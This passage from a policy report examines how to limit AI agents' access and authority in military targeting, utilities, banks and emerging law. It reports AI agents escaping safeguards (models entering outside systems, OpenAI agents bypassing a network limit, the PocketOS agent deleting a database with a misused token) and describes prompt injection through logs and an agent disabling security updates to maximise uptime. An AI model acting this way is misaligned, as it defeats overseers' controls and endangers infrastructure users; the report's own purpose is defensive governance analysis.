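The second case is a drone that has lost its radio link. This happens often in Ukraine, where jamming is routine and drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. The drone can return or land, continue towards a target a person has already chosen, or look for a new target by itself. The first two options stay within what a person authorised, but the third gives the drone a new permission when nobody can withdraw it.

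The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 prohibited the third option for semi-autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon has permission to select targets from the start, so the question is how far that permission extends. If the link is lost, operators can't withdraw the permission, just as a laboratory enforcement point that is offline keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. A short expiry is the remedy in both cases. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 20 minutes could reach any point in an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If its permission to attack ends after five minutes and covers only a circle two kilometres in radius, the area in which it may attack falls to under 13 square kilometres.

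An enemy who can jam the radio may also be able to jam satellite navigation, and a drone that doesn't know where it is can't reliably stay inside a circle. It should therefore lose its permission to attack when its position becomes too uncertain. Armed forces will have good reason to dislike this restriction, because it lets the enemy disarm the drone with a jammer. A commander might reasonably reject it for attacks on tanks on an empty front line, but it is easier to justify in a town. The Senate draft would require a means of intervention, and the final text should specify whether one that stops working under jamming is enough.

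An agent that only ranks targets can still determine which ones officers examine, though it looks like the safest of the three because it has no connection to a weapon and officers can ignore it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sorts 1,000 possible targets and officers have time to examine only the top 50. The ranking then excludes the other 950 from review and marks the 50 as important before officers start examining them.

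Speed makes this worse even if the agent is as accurate as the analysts it replaces. If 4% of nominations are mistaken and officers catch half of the mistakes, they will approve one wrongful strike every five days at ten nominations a day, and two every day at 100. The second figure assumes that officers still catch half of the mistakes with a tenth of the time to review each target.

None of the rules in the table would prevent this. Useful restrictions would apply to the ranking. Officers could require the agent to attach the date and source of each piece of evidence, and could have the system hold back any fixed target whose information is more than, say, 90 days old until somebody confirms it. A second program with no access to the ranking could compare each site with public maps. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automated checks of that kind, which would mean using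 more AI in targeting. Speed is a poor reason to skip such a check on a fixed building, because the building won't move while the check is done.

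## Agents in critical infrastructure

Most of the AI agents that utilities and their suppliers have described publicly analyze data and make recommendations, while a person still operates the equipment. Strict access limits would barely affect those agents, but would affect the few that write to live systems. The limits should also cover some agents that appear to do only paperwork.

### The levels of the Purdue Model

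The Purdue Model sorts a site's computers by how far they are from the physical process. The table applies the model to a waterworks, and its last column comes from the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025.

| Level | In a waterworks | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pumps, valves, chlorine sensors | Source of data for training models |
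| 1: local controllers | The controller that runs one pump | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens for one treatment line | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, planning, email | LLMs and agents that improve office work or analyse exported data |

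According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. A predictive model here is a narrow program that turns sensor readings into a figure, such as the chance that a pump will fail this month. This division is common practice rather than a rule. It is still a sensible default, because a command from the billing office has to pass through several layers of equipment before it reaches a valve, and the company can put a checkpoint at each one.

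Software running at one level can still affect systems at other levels. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days, although it had no evidence that the attackers had reached the controls. An agent that damaged the same business systems could have stopped the pipeline without any permission below level 4.

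An agent close to the equipment may be fairly safe if it can only read data. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from a German business publisher, compares two agents in the electricity industry. One, from the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, works in the grid control room but only reads data and runs fixed analysis tools. The other works in a planning office, where it asks for missing documents and copies details from them into the planning records. Staff check its work during the pilot. If such an agent recorded a buried cable in the wrong place and nobody noticed, an excavator could hit it. The article concludes that a company should consider each step of the work and whether the agent may write data, rather than allow or ban agents by department.

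### What the nine agencies advise

The firmest advice in the guidance is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning decisions about physical safety. The agencies advise this because LLMs can invent plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions alone. An LLM therefore shouldn't decide whether to close a reactor's feed valve as the pressure rises. The advice is less clear about an LLM that summarises the alarms for the operator who makes that decision.

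The guidance is more specific about getting data out of a plant. An agent on the business network would normally log in to the plant's historian to request data such as last night's pressures. This requires an account inside the plant and an opening in its firewall, and an intruder could use both. The agencies prefer that a program inside the plant send a copy of the data to an intermediate computer, which records the transfer. The agent then reads the copy and has no standing connection into the plant. For data that has to reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer, which a data diode can enforce in hardware.

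The drawback is delay. If the plant sends a copy every 15 minutes, the agent's information can be 15 minutes old, which is recent enough to plan maintenance but too old to control a pump.

When AI only advises, CISA would send its recommendations back into the plant through the existing process for approving changes. When AI directly updates control logic, the agencies want a person to have to step in at certain points. A safety threshold, a second sensor's reading or a change in the plant's state could trigger this. The agencies also want the logs to identify the AI separately from people and other machines.

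The guidance recommends that operators be able to bypass a failing AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. They should decide in advance how poor its performance must be before they do so. The fallback depends on people who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes those skills. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, a voltage reading or their own senses. A utility could go further and switch the agent off on an unannounced day each month to test whether the fallback works before it is needed in an emergency.

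All of this guidance is voluntary, unlike NERC's access rules or the duties that EU law will place on high-risk AI. It also leaves each operator to set its own numerical limits, so two water companies could both follow it in good faith and give their agents very different powers.

### Agents already at work

Agents in infrastructure fall into three groups: those that advise, those that act within bounds and those that act freely.

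Advisory agents are the easiest to find. Duke Energy, a large US electricity company, uses agents to prepare the studies it must complete before a new power station can connect to the grid. Preparing the data used to take about two weeks and now takes hours, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Those figures come from AWS, which sells the service. Conventional simulation software does the physics calculations, and Duke's engineers make the final decisions.

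In Brazil, the water company Águas do Rio monitors 15 groups of pumps by analysing the current and voltage of their motors. Exame's *Com IA preditiva, Águas do Rio antecipa falhas e acelera consertos* (2026) describes an alert about a worn electrical connection in a station that serves about 100,000 people. The company fixed the connection in a planned two-hour repair instead of an emergency repair that could have taken eight hours. The system uses predictive models and isn't an agent in the sense used here, but it is useful without access to the pumps' controls.

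Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five agents in July that run inside its control platform, well below the business levels of a plant's network (Emerson 2026). One explains why a steam turbine's start-up has stalled and recommends a remedy. Another ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once. Emerson says operators always retain command.

An agent that ranks alarms, like one that ranks military targets, influences what people look at first. In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed without alerting anyone. For more than an hour, operators didn't realise how serious the grid's problems were, and the blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. An agent that wrongly ranked a critical alarm last could have a similar effect. Operators should therefore keep the complete, unranked list on a separate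 screen that the agent can't change.

Some agents can act within set limits. The German planning pilot, for example, can write only to records that staff check. In telecommunications, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent in March 2025 that looks for problems in the mobile network and can act to fix them. Waymo's driverless taxis are a much more developed example in transport. The software drives without anyone approving each turn, but only inside a mapped area, and it can ask remote staff for help.

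A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that having agents ask a person to confirm decisions can cause delays when demand is highest. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. With lights out across much of the city, many cars asked at once, and some blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them coped. A utility whose agents all refer decisions to the same control room during a storm should expect a similar queue.

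An agent in the third group would operate live equipment with no fixed bounds and no approval. None of these companies describes such an agent, although a company that ran one would have little reason to publicize it.

If a country adopted strict limits, agents could read copies of plant data, but they could change live systems only within bounds enforced by software outside the agent. Anything else would need a person's approval.

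| Deployment | Effect of strict limits |
|---|---|
| Duke Energy's connection studies | None |
| Fraunhofer's control-room agent | None, if it reads a copy of the data |
| Águas do Rio's pump monitoring | None, if data only flows out |
| Emerson's plant agents | Small: a read-only identity and an unranked alarm list |
| German grid-planning pilot | Small, since staff already check its entries |
| Deutsche Telekom's network agent | Moderate: fixed bounds for each type of correction |
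| Waymo's taxis | Small, because the service already has bounds |
| An agent that runs a plant freely | Stopped |

A rule that a person must approve every action would end Waymo's service and remove much of the reason to use a network agent, but it would change nothing for systems that only give advice.

### How US banks narrowed access

Banks are also critical infrastructure, and some have begun to restrict their own agents without waiting for a law. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized US banks had done so in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. The banks had already blocked outside companies' agents from making transactions in customer accounts.

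Four unnamed sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and keeping test environments separate from daily operations. One said that banks were limiting how long an agent can keep working and blocking its access to passwords and records.

Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started to use an employee's credentials. This is the right thing to look for after the PocketOS deletion, in which the agent used a token meant for something else. The banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and find any processes it had started. Since stopping an agent can interrupt a bank's work, some are testing backups for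 loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

The report doesn't say how many banks have taken each step, and several of the details rest on one source. No bank had suffered such an incident, so the measures reflect what banks fear, and it isn't yet known which ones work. Some banks were also far from prepared. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, asked 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, and 34% chose kill switches. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* gets its headline figure by adding the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators. A bank may still have some measures in the area where it is least prepared. A JPMorgan Chase paper on the website of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, says that many practices for governing agents "remain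 nascent".

A utility could copy most of these measures, but its backups are harder to arrange. A bank can process loans by hand for a day, whereas a waterworks that disconnects the agent adjusting its chlorine needs something else to take over within minutes.

### The argument from defensive speed

An attacker's agent can work all night without waiting for approval. A utility whose own agent must wait for an engineer may lose to an opponent with the same technology and fewer rules. Suppose an intruder starts with one computer and doubles the number it controls every ten minutes. The utility's agent can end the attack by isolating the first computer immediately, but if it has to wait half an hour for approval, the intruder will control eight.

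The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* says that attackers already use AI to find and exploit flaws faster. It also advises letting AI run several planned responses "at machine speed". Wide access has also proved useful. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reported that Anthropic's model had flagged scores of weaknesses at the few large US banks that could use it.

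But the Mythos case supports wide access for finding problems more than for fixing them. The banks' repairs and upgrades risked disrupting customers, so someone had to decide what to change and when.

The same Australian guidance would let an agent make changes on its own only if they are narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Disconnecting an office laptop meets all three conditions, and staff can reconnect it in the morning. Disconnecting the server that controls a chemical reaction may not be reversible. Under this guidance, the agent in the doubling example doesn't have to wait if the first infected machine is an ordinary computer.

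Giving a defensive agent wide permission to make changes also makes it a target. The agent reads logs, and an attacker can write to them, for instance by trying to log in under a username that contains an instruction. If the agent followed that instruction, the attacker would gain its access and speed. The guidance warns of prompt injection through logs for this reason. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports a similar disagreement inside companies, where executives rush to automate while front-line security teams warn of severe risks.

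Security software with privileged access to many computers can do great damage even when no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks, even though the company withdrew the file in little over an hour. An agent able to change every machine in a utility could make a comparable mistake before anyone could reverse it.

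The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tries to keep the benefits of agents by advising organisations to start with low-risk uses and expand autonomy gradually. Its July statement on the Hugging Face intrusion kept to this advice while calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. The guidance it wrote with five partner agencies adds that organisations should keep evaluating agents and withdraw access after failures. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises that guidance as putting the ability to reverse and contain an agent's mistakes before efficiency.

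A utility could apply this by first having the agent recommend which computers to isolate while staff decide. At 20 recommendations a day, 15 days without a mistake would show that the error rate is probably below 1%. That still allows up to one wrongful isolation every five days, which is tolerable for laptops but not for control servers, so staff would keep deciding on those for much longer.

This does not fully answer the objection. If a utility is attacked on the third day, its agent can only recommend actions, and an attacker with a new method may do something that nobody has approved a response to. The utility can reduce this risk by preparing a wider set of permissions that a duty engineer can switch on for an hour, much as a ship's captain can switch on automatic missile defence. Some attacks that a less restricted agent would have stopped will still succeed. No one knows whether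 that loss is larger than the damage from mistaken or hijacked defensive agents, because there are no comparable figures for the two. The case for giving the agent more freedom is fairly strong for office computers but much weaker where a wrong disconnection could injure someone.

### An agent that writes the maintenance schedule

An agent might only decide when crews service equipment, without operating any valves. Products of this kind are arriving. *VODA.ai Introduces Advisor, a Conversational and Agentic Decision Support AI* (2026) announces one that helps water utilities plan which pipes to replace. Such an agent sits near the top of the Purdue Model, and a list of its tools would show a calendar and some read-only data.

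Its effects still reach level 0. Suppose a pumping station needs only one of its two pumps, and each is broken 2% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then broken 0.04% of the time. While a crew services one pump, the chance of having no working pump rises to 2%, which is 50 times as high but acceptable for a few hours. An agent might book both pumps for the same morning to save a second trip, which would leave the station unable to pump.

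Postponing a test can be worse, because nothing happens at first. For example, an interlock that staff test once a year might be out of action 1% of the time, like those in the earlier accident calculation. If the agent reschedules the test so that the interval becomes three years, that rises to 3%, which triples the risk.

An agent can do this without intending harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent that is meant to maximise a system's uptime and might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent with a budget target could similarly find that skipping inspections saves money every month and rarely causes a failure that month.

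People make the same choice. In 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded the regulator to let it delay a safety inspection by about six weeks. In early 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the coolant. The damage had taken years to develop, so the delay kept the reactor running longer in that condition.

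CISA's guidance includes a fictional case of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for a wrong prediction is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure is usually more dangerous, though false alarms matter too. For example, 15 groups of pumps, as in Rio, might each develop one real fault a year. Software that checks each group daily, catches 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks would produce about 14 real alarms and 55 false ones a year. An agent that booked a crew for every alarm would waste four visits in five, and those crews would be unavailable for other work.

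Permission to change the test dates of protective equipment is therefore privileged access, since it lets the agent weaken a critical system, while permission to reschedule a job like repainting the fence is not. The utility can enforce this distinction in its scheduling software. The agent could move ordinary jobs freely, but the software would reject any plan that stopped both pumps, and an engineer would have to approve any delay to a safety test. Most calendar entries would need no approval, so the engineer would have time to read the few that did.

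### A fault that no person can clear in time

When a tree falls on a power line, the current can rise to many times its normal value. On a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the fault and a circuit breaker opens, typically within three to five cycles of the alternating current, or 50 to 83 milliseconds on the 60-hertz US grid. A person who reacted in five seconds would let the fault last at least 60 times as long. It would release proportionally more heat, and nearby generators could fall out of step with the grid long before the five seconds were up.

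An LLM is also too slow for this job, and a connection to a cloud service would add delay. CISA's guidance notes that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology. The relay already handles disconnections, so the absurdity of requiring human approval for each one is no reason to give the job to an agent.

Human judgement enters earlier, when an engineer chooses the relay's settings. Many relays on local lines wait for a time given by a standard curve:

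*t* = *M* × 0.14 / ((*I*/*I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1),

where *t* is the delay in seconds, *I* is the current, *I*ₛ is the current above which the relay starts to act, and *M* is a multiplier that the engineer selects. Suppose that *M* is 0.1, *I*ₛ is 200 amps and a fault draws 2,000 amps. The relay trips after about 0.3 seconds. If someone raises *I*ₛ to 1,000 amps, it takes about one second. At 2,500 amps it never trips for this fault.

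An agent with permission to edit a relay's settings can thus disable the protection without sending a command to a breaker. It might do so for an apparently good reason, such as reducing needless power cuts on hot afternoons when demand is high. Overly sensitive settings also do harm. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault, which pushed their load onto other lines and spread the collapse. An agent can usefully propose settings and test them in a simulation, but an engineer should approve them, and the agent should have no credential for the relay.

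Some events unfold more slowly than a relay acts but faster than a person can respond. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, about half a minute passed between the first large loss of generation and the collapse of the grid. An agent might take a few steps in that time, while operators could hardly finish discussing the problem. The case for letting an agent act without approval is strongest in such events. The agent would still have to do better than conventional automatic controls, which work in the same interval and are far easier for engineers to test thoroughly.

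After a breaker opens to cut off a damaged section of line, sending power around that section can restore supply to most customers within minutes. An agent could choose among switching plans that engineers have approved in advance. The command to put the damaged line back into service should wait until the repair crew confirms that everyone is clear, however many customers are still without power, because a worker may be touching the line.

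## Which deployments existing and proposed laws cover

A law can define which AI agents it covers by the model's capability, by the sector where an organisation uses the agent, or by the agent's authority, meaning what it can reach and change. Most of the laws and bills of 2026 use capability or sector. Authority is usually a better measure of the danger, but it is harder to check from outside.

### Five agents under three definitions

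The differences are easiest to see with a few invented agents.

- A literature agent works in a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. It searches published papers and writes summaries, and has no credential for any instrument or freezer.
- An ordering agent designs experiments for a small biotechnology company and sends them to a cloud laboratory.
- A target-ranking agent sorts possible targets for military officers to examine.
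- A scheduling agent at a waterworks decides when crews service the pumps and test the interlocks.
- An office agent drafts emails and files documents for an engineering contractor. One of the folders it can read happens to contain a password for the waterworks' control system.

| Agent | Does a capability rule cover it? | Does a sector rule? | Does an authority rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Depends on the model | Yes | No |
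| Ordering | Depends on the model | Only if the law lists cloud laboratories | Yes |
| Target-ranking | Depends on the model | Yes, unless the law exempts armed forces | Only if advice counts as authority |
| Scheduling | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes, if control of safety tests counts |
| Office | Depends on the model | No, because the contractor isn't a water company | Only if access that nobody assigned counts |

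All five might well run on the same model, and a capability rule would then treat them identically. If the model is above the threshold, the laboratory faces the same duties for searching papers as the armed forces do for ranking targets. If it is below, no rule applies and the office agent keeps its password. Capability does matter, because a more capable model is more likely to find the password and work out what it opens. But PocketOS lost its database to an ordinary mistake of the kind a mediocre model can also make.

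The best argument for a capability rule is that it can deal with harmful advice, such as a literature agent explaining how to make a virus more contagious. Access limits don't stop such advice. A capability rule also needs far fewer inspectors than access limits do, because a handful of developers make the leading models, while almost any office can run an agent.

A sector rule can rely on existing regulators who know the equipment. But it covers every agent inside a regulated facility, even one that only searches scientific literature, and none outside it, even one run by a contractor who has a password to the facility's systems.

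Which agents an authority rule covers depends heavily on how it defines authority. If authority means the permissions someone assigned, the rule doesn't cover the office agent, because nobody meant it to have the password. If it means effective authority, which is everything the agent can cause the system to do, the rule covers the office agent but probably not the target-ranking agent, which only produces a list. If it also includes influence over people's decisions, the rule covers the target-ranking agent, but also the literature agent and nearly every other agent that gives advice.

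An agent's authority can change quickly. A contractor's office agent could gain access to a waterworks' controls when somebody saves a password in a shared folder, and lose it when somebody deletes the file. If the law covered only agents with such access, it could start and stop applying to the contractor without the contractor noticing. Lawmakers could avoid this by putting the duty on the owner of the protected system. The waterworks would then have to know which software can log in to its controls, whoever runs that software, and require more than a password to log in.

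US pathogen rules already make the registered laboratory responsible for controlling access. But the approvals are for people, so a laboratory would have to guess whether a scientist's approval extends to an AI agent she uses.

A legislature can also combine definitions, using sector to decide which systems need protection and authority to decide which agents need limits. This would not restrict the literature agent, and safeguards could still increase with an agent's authority, as Tsipursky proposes.

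### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties that apply to a system depend mainly on its sector and purpose. The heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to systems classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, or it can have one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

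Annex III of the EU AI Act covers eight areas, including critical infrastructure but not laboratories or weapons. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, lists all eight areas with their new deadlines.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not cover the target-ranking agent. It also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This second exclusion probably covers a literature agent that a university builds for itself, but not a general office assistant that a scientist uses for the same searches, because the assistant's developer built it for many purposes. The difference has little practical effect, because Annex III has no laboratory entry and neither agent is therefore likely to be high-risk.

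The product route might still cover some laboratory robots. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists machinery and medical devices as examples of regulated products. AI that stops a robot arm from hitting a technician could therefore be covered. That would make the arm safer for people nearby, but it wouldn't restrict what customers can order from a cloud laboratory.

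For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, identifies three conditions that a system must meet together.

1. Its intended use is as a safety component, which directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
2. It serves critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
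3. Its user is a "critical entity", a status that governments give to important operators under a separate EU directive.

The first condition decides most cases. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of draft examples, classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include demand forecasts for the grid, assistants that give recommendations, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, and software that only monitors a grid's networks for cyberattacks.

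These examples classify systems by their purpose, which can be a poor guide to what they are able to control. A pressure sensor controls nothing, while an agent that runs a town's pumps to save electricity could drain a reservoir. McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft nonetheless leaves out systems that only optimise performance or cost.

The pump agent could arguably be included anyway. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a second test, under which a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. But the Commission relies little on this test in its infrastructure examples. For instance, it excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm isn't direct, even though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply.

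The draft's statements about grid software are also hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, but not when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. An agent in a control room could fit both descriptions.

The scheduling agent is a borderline case. McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions includes supervising another system that performs a safety function, and an agent that sets the test dates for interlocks arguably does this. But the Commission treats most maintenance tools as merely precautionary, so the agent is probably not covered. The office agent is more clearly not covered, because its purpose is paperwork.

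Of the three settings, the AI Act therefore clearly covers only infrastructure, and even there it may not cover the scheduling agent or the agent with the password. Other EU laws deal with cybersecurity, so this gap isn't necessarily a flaw in a law about AI products. But a utility can't take "not high-risk" to mean that an agent is safe to connect.

Because of the third condition, a supplier may not know whether the agent it is selling is high-risk, since a utility doesn't have to disclose that it is a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald notes that the utility can instead demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

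None of these duties applies yet. The EU has moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives private utilities an incentive to install agents early. Suppliers replace models several times a year, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

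The classification could also change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Federal policy in the United States

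The United States has no general federal law on what AI agents may access, and the White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before they release a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order bars reading the framework as authorizing mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

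The clause concerns only the development and release of models, so it doesn't address whether a grid regulator may require utilities to keep AI agents away from their relays. An executive order also cannot stop Congress from creating a licence.

The order mentions agents in one place. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, it tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. This does not cover a contractor who carelessly leaves a password in a shared folder.

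On 29 September, Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agree to make sure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

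That commitment concerns access and addresses the incidents of the summer fairly directly. But it is not legally binding, and it covers the companies that make models, so a waterworks that gives its agent too much access does not violate the accord. The accord also sets no common test method, so two auditors could examine similar controls and reach different conclusions.

### Bills in Congress

The clearest capability-based proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers AI capable of planning and carrying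 out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved. MeriTalk reports that Sanders' office cited the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems to justify the bill.

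If the model behind the five invented agents met the definition, the ban would stop all of them, including the one that searches papers. If it didn't, the pause would stop its developer from building certain successors, but the office agent would still have its password. The sponsors could fairly reply that they are trying to prevent a different disaster, in which a future system defeats any restriction on its access, and that a rule about passwords would not stop such a system.

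Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation as part of the bill's definition. This criterion connects the two approaches. The capacity depends partly on how well other people secure their systems, so a model could lose some of it when a supplier repairs a flaw.

Crowell & Moring describe several other bills that deal with agents or with the most advanced models.

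| Bill | What it would do | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Frontier developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a technical means of shutdown, which the homeland security secretary could order after certain catastrophes | "Covered entities" |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Direct NIST to write standards for using agents securely | Organisations that use agents |
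| AI Agent Accountability Act | Make developers and operators liable when agents hack | Both |
| AI AGENT Act | Let verified agents use major online platforms | Platforms and consumers |

The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to a rule on what agents are authorized to do, because its standard for secure use would have to cover permissions, but following the standard would be voluntary. The AI AGENT Act would mostly widen access.

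The liability bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses a gap in US computer-crime laws. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that these laws generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. A victim can already sue for negligence. Under the bill, the contractor might have to pay if its office agent used the password to break in. That risk might persuade the contractor to search its folders, but the law would apply only after an intrusion.

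None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's guide for companies, *United States*. Like the defence bills, they expire if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

### Montana and other states

Montana has a law on AI that controls infrastructure, but it requires very little. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when such a system wholly or partly controls a critical facility. The organisation using the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised standard, such as NIST's. It must do this "after deploying the system", but the section sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

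Montana's original bill would have required the organisation to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. CISA recommends a similar fallback for any plant.

Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) narrows the law further. It covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it does not define. It excludes narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, and natural-language tools that give information or recommendations, provided those tools have an acceptable use policy that bans unlawful content. Most chat assistants have such a policy. An agent that opens valves does more than recommend, so it probably remains covered. The scheduling agent might be excluded because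 its work is arguably preparatory, and the office agent doesn't control the plant unless it uses the password.

Montana's duty is part of the Right to Compute Act, whose main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. The act lists a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure among the compelling interests that can justify a restriction. A county that wanted to ban agents from its waterworks might have to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough.

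Other states regulate developers. Tam describes California's law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam separately advises companies to consider restricting AI permissions and preparing a way to disable autonomous functions, measures that remain voluntary for most companies.

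### China's rules on agents

China has gone furthest towards addressing agents' authority in national policy. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented them as part of the drive to spread AI through the economy. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official blamed agents' "high autonomy and elevated permissions" for risks such as unauthorised actions.

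China's guidelines on AI agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into three classes: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say, and agents must stay within what users authorised. The guidelines don't list which decisions fall into each class, so a company can't yet tell from them whether an agent may reset a pump.

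A second part of the guidelines varies oversight by sector. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on self-assessment and industry rules.

The office agent is a problem for both parts. Its sector puts it in the lighter tier. If the employee who runs it is entitled to use the plant password, the agent might not be exceeding its user's authorisation when it uses that password. The rule only restricts agents that exceed the access their users gave them, so it doesn't prevent a user from granting too much.

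The guidelines also promote the agents they regulate, including those that dispatch electricity or connect to scientific instruments, where the boundaries matter most. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of losing control exaggerated because they think people can always impose hard limits on computing, credit and permissions. That confidence looks too strong, because two months after the guidelines appeared, OpenAI's agents got through a network limit that the company had tested.

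### Who could check

Any access rule needs somebody to check it, and the four likely candidates would see different things.

| Checker | What it could see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Permissions, gateway logs, the equipment itself | Changes the supplier makes to the model, and passwords nobody remembers |
| Sector regulator | Official access records, incident reports, the same failure at several companies | Anything missing from the records |
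| Auditor | A sample of agents, tested directly | Agents outside the sample, and changes after the visit |
| Insurer | Answers on application forms, claims from many customers | Daily operation, and harm above the policy limit |

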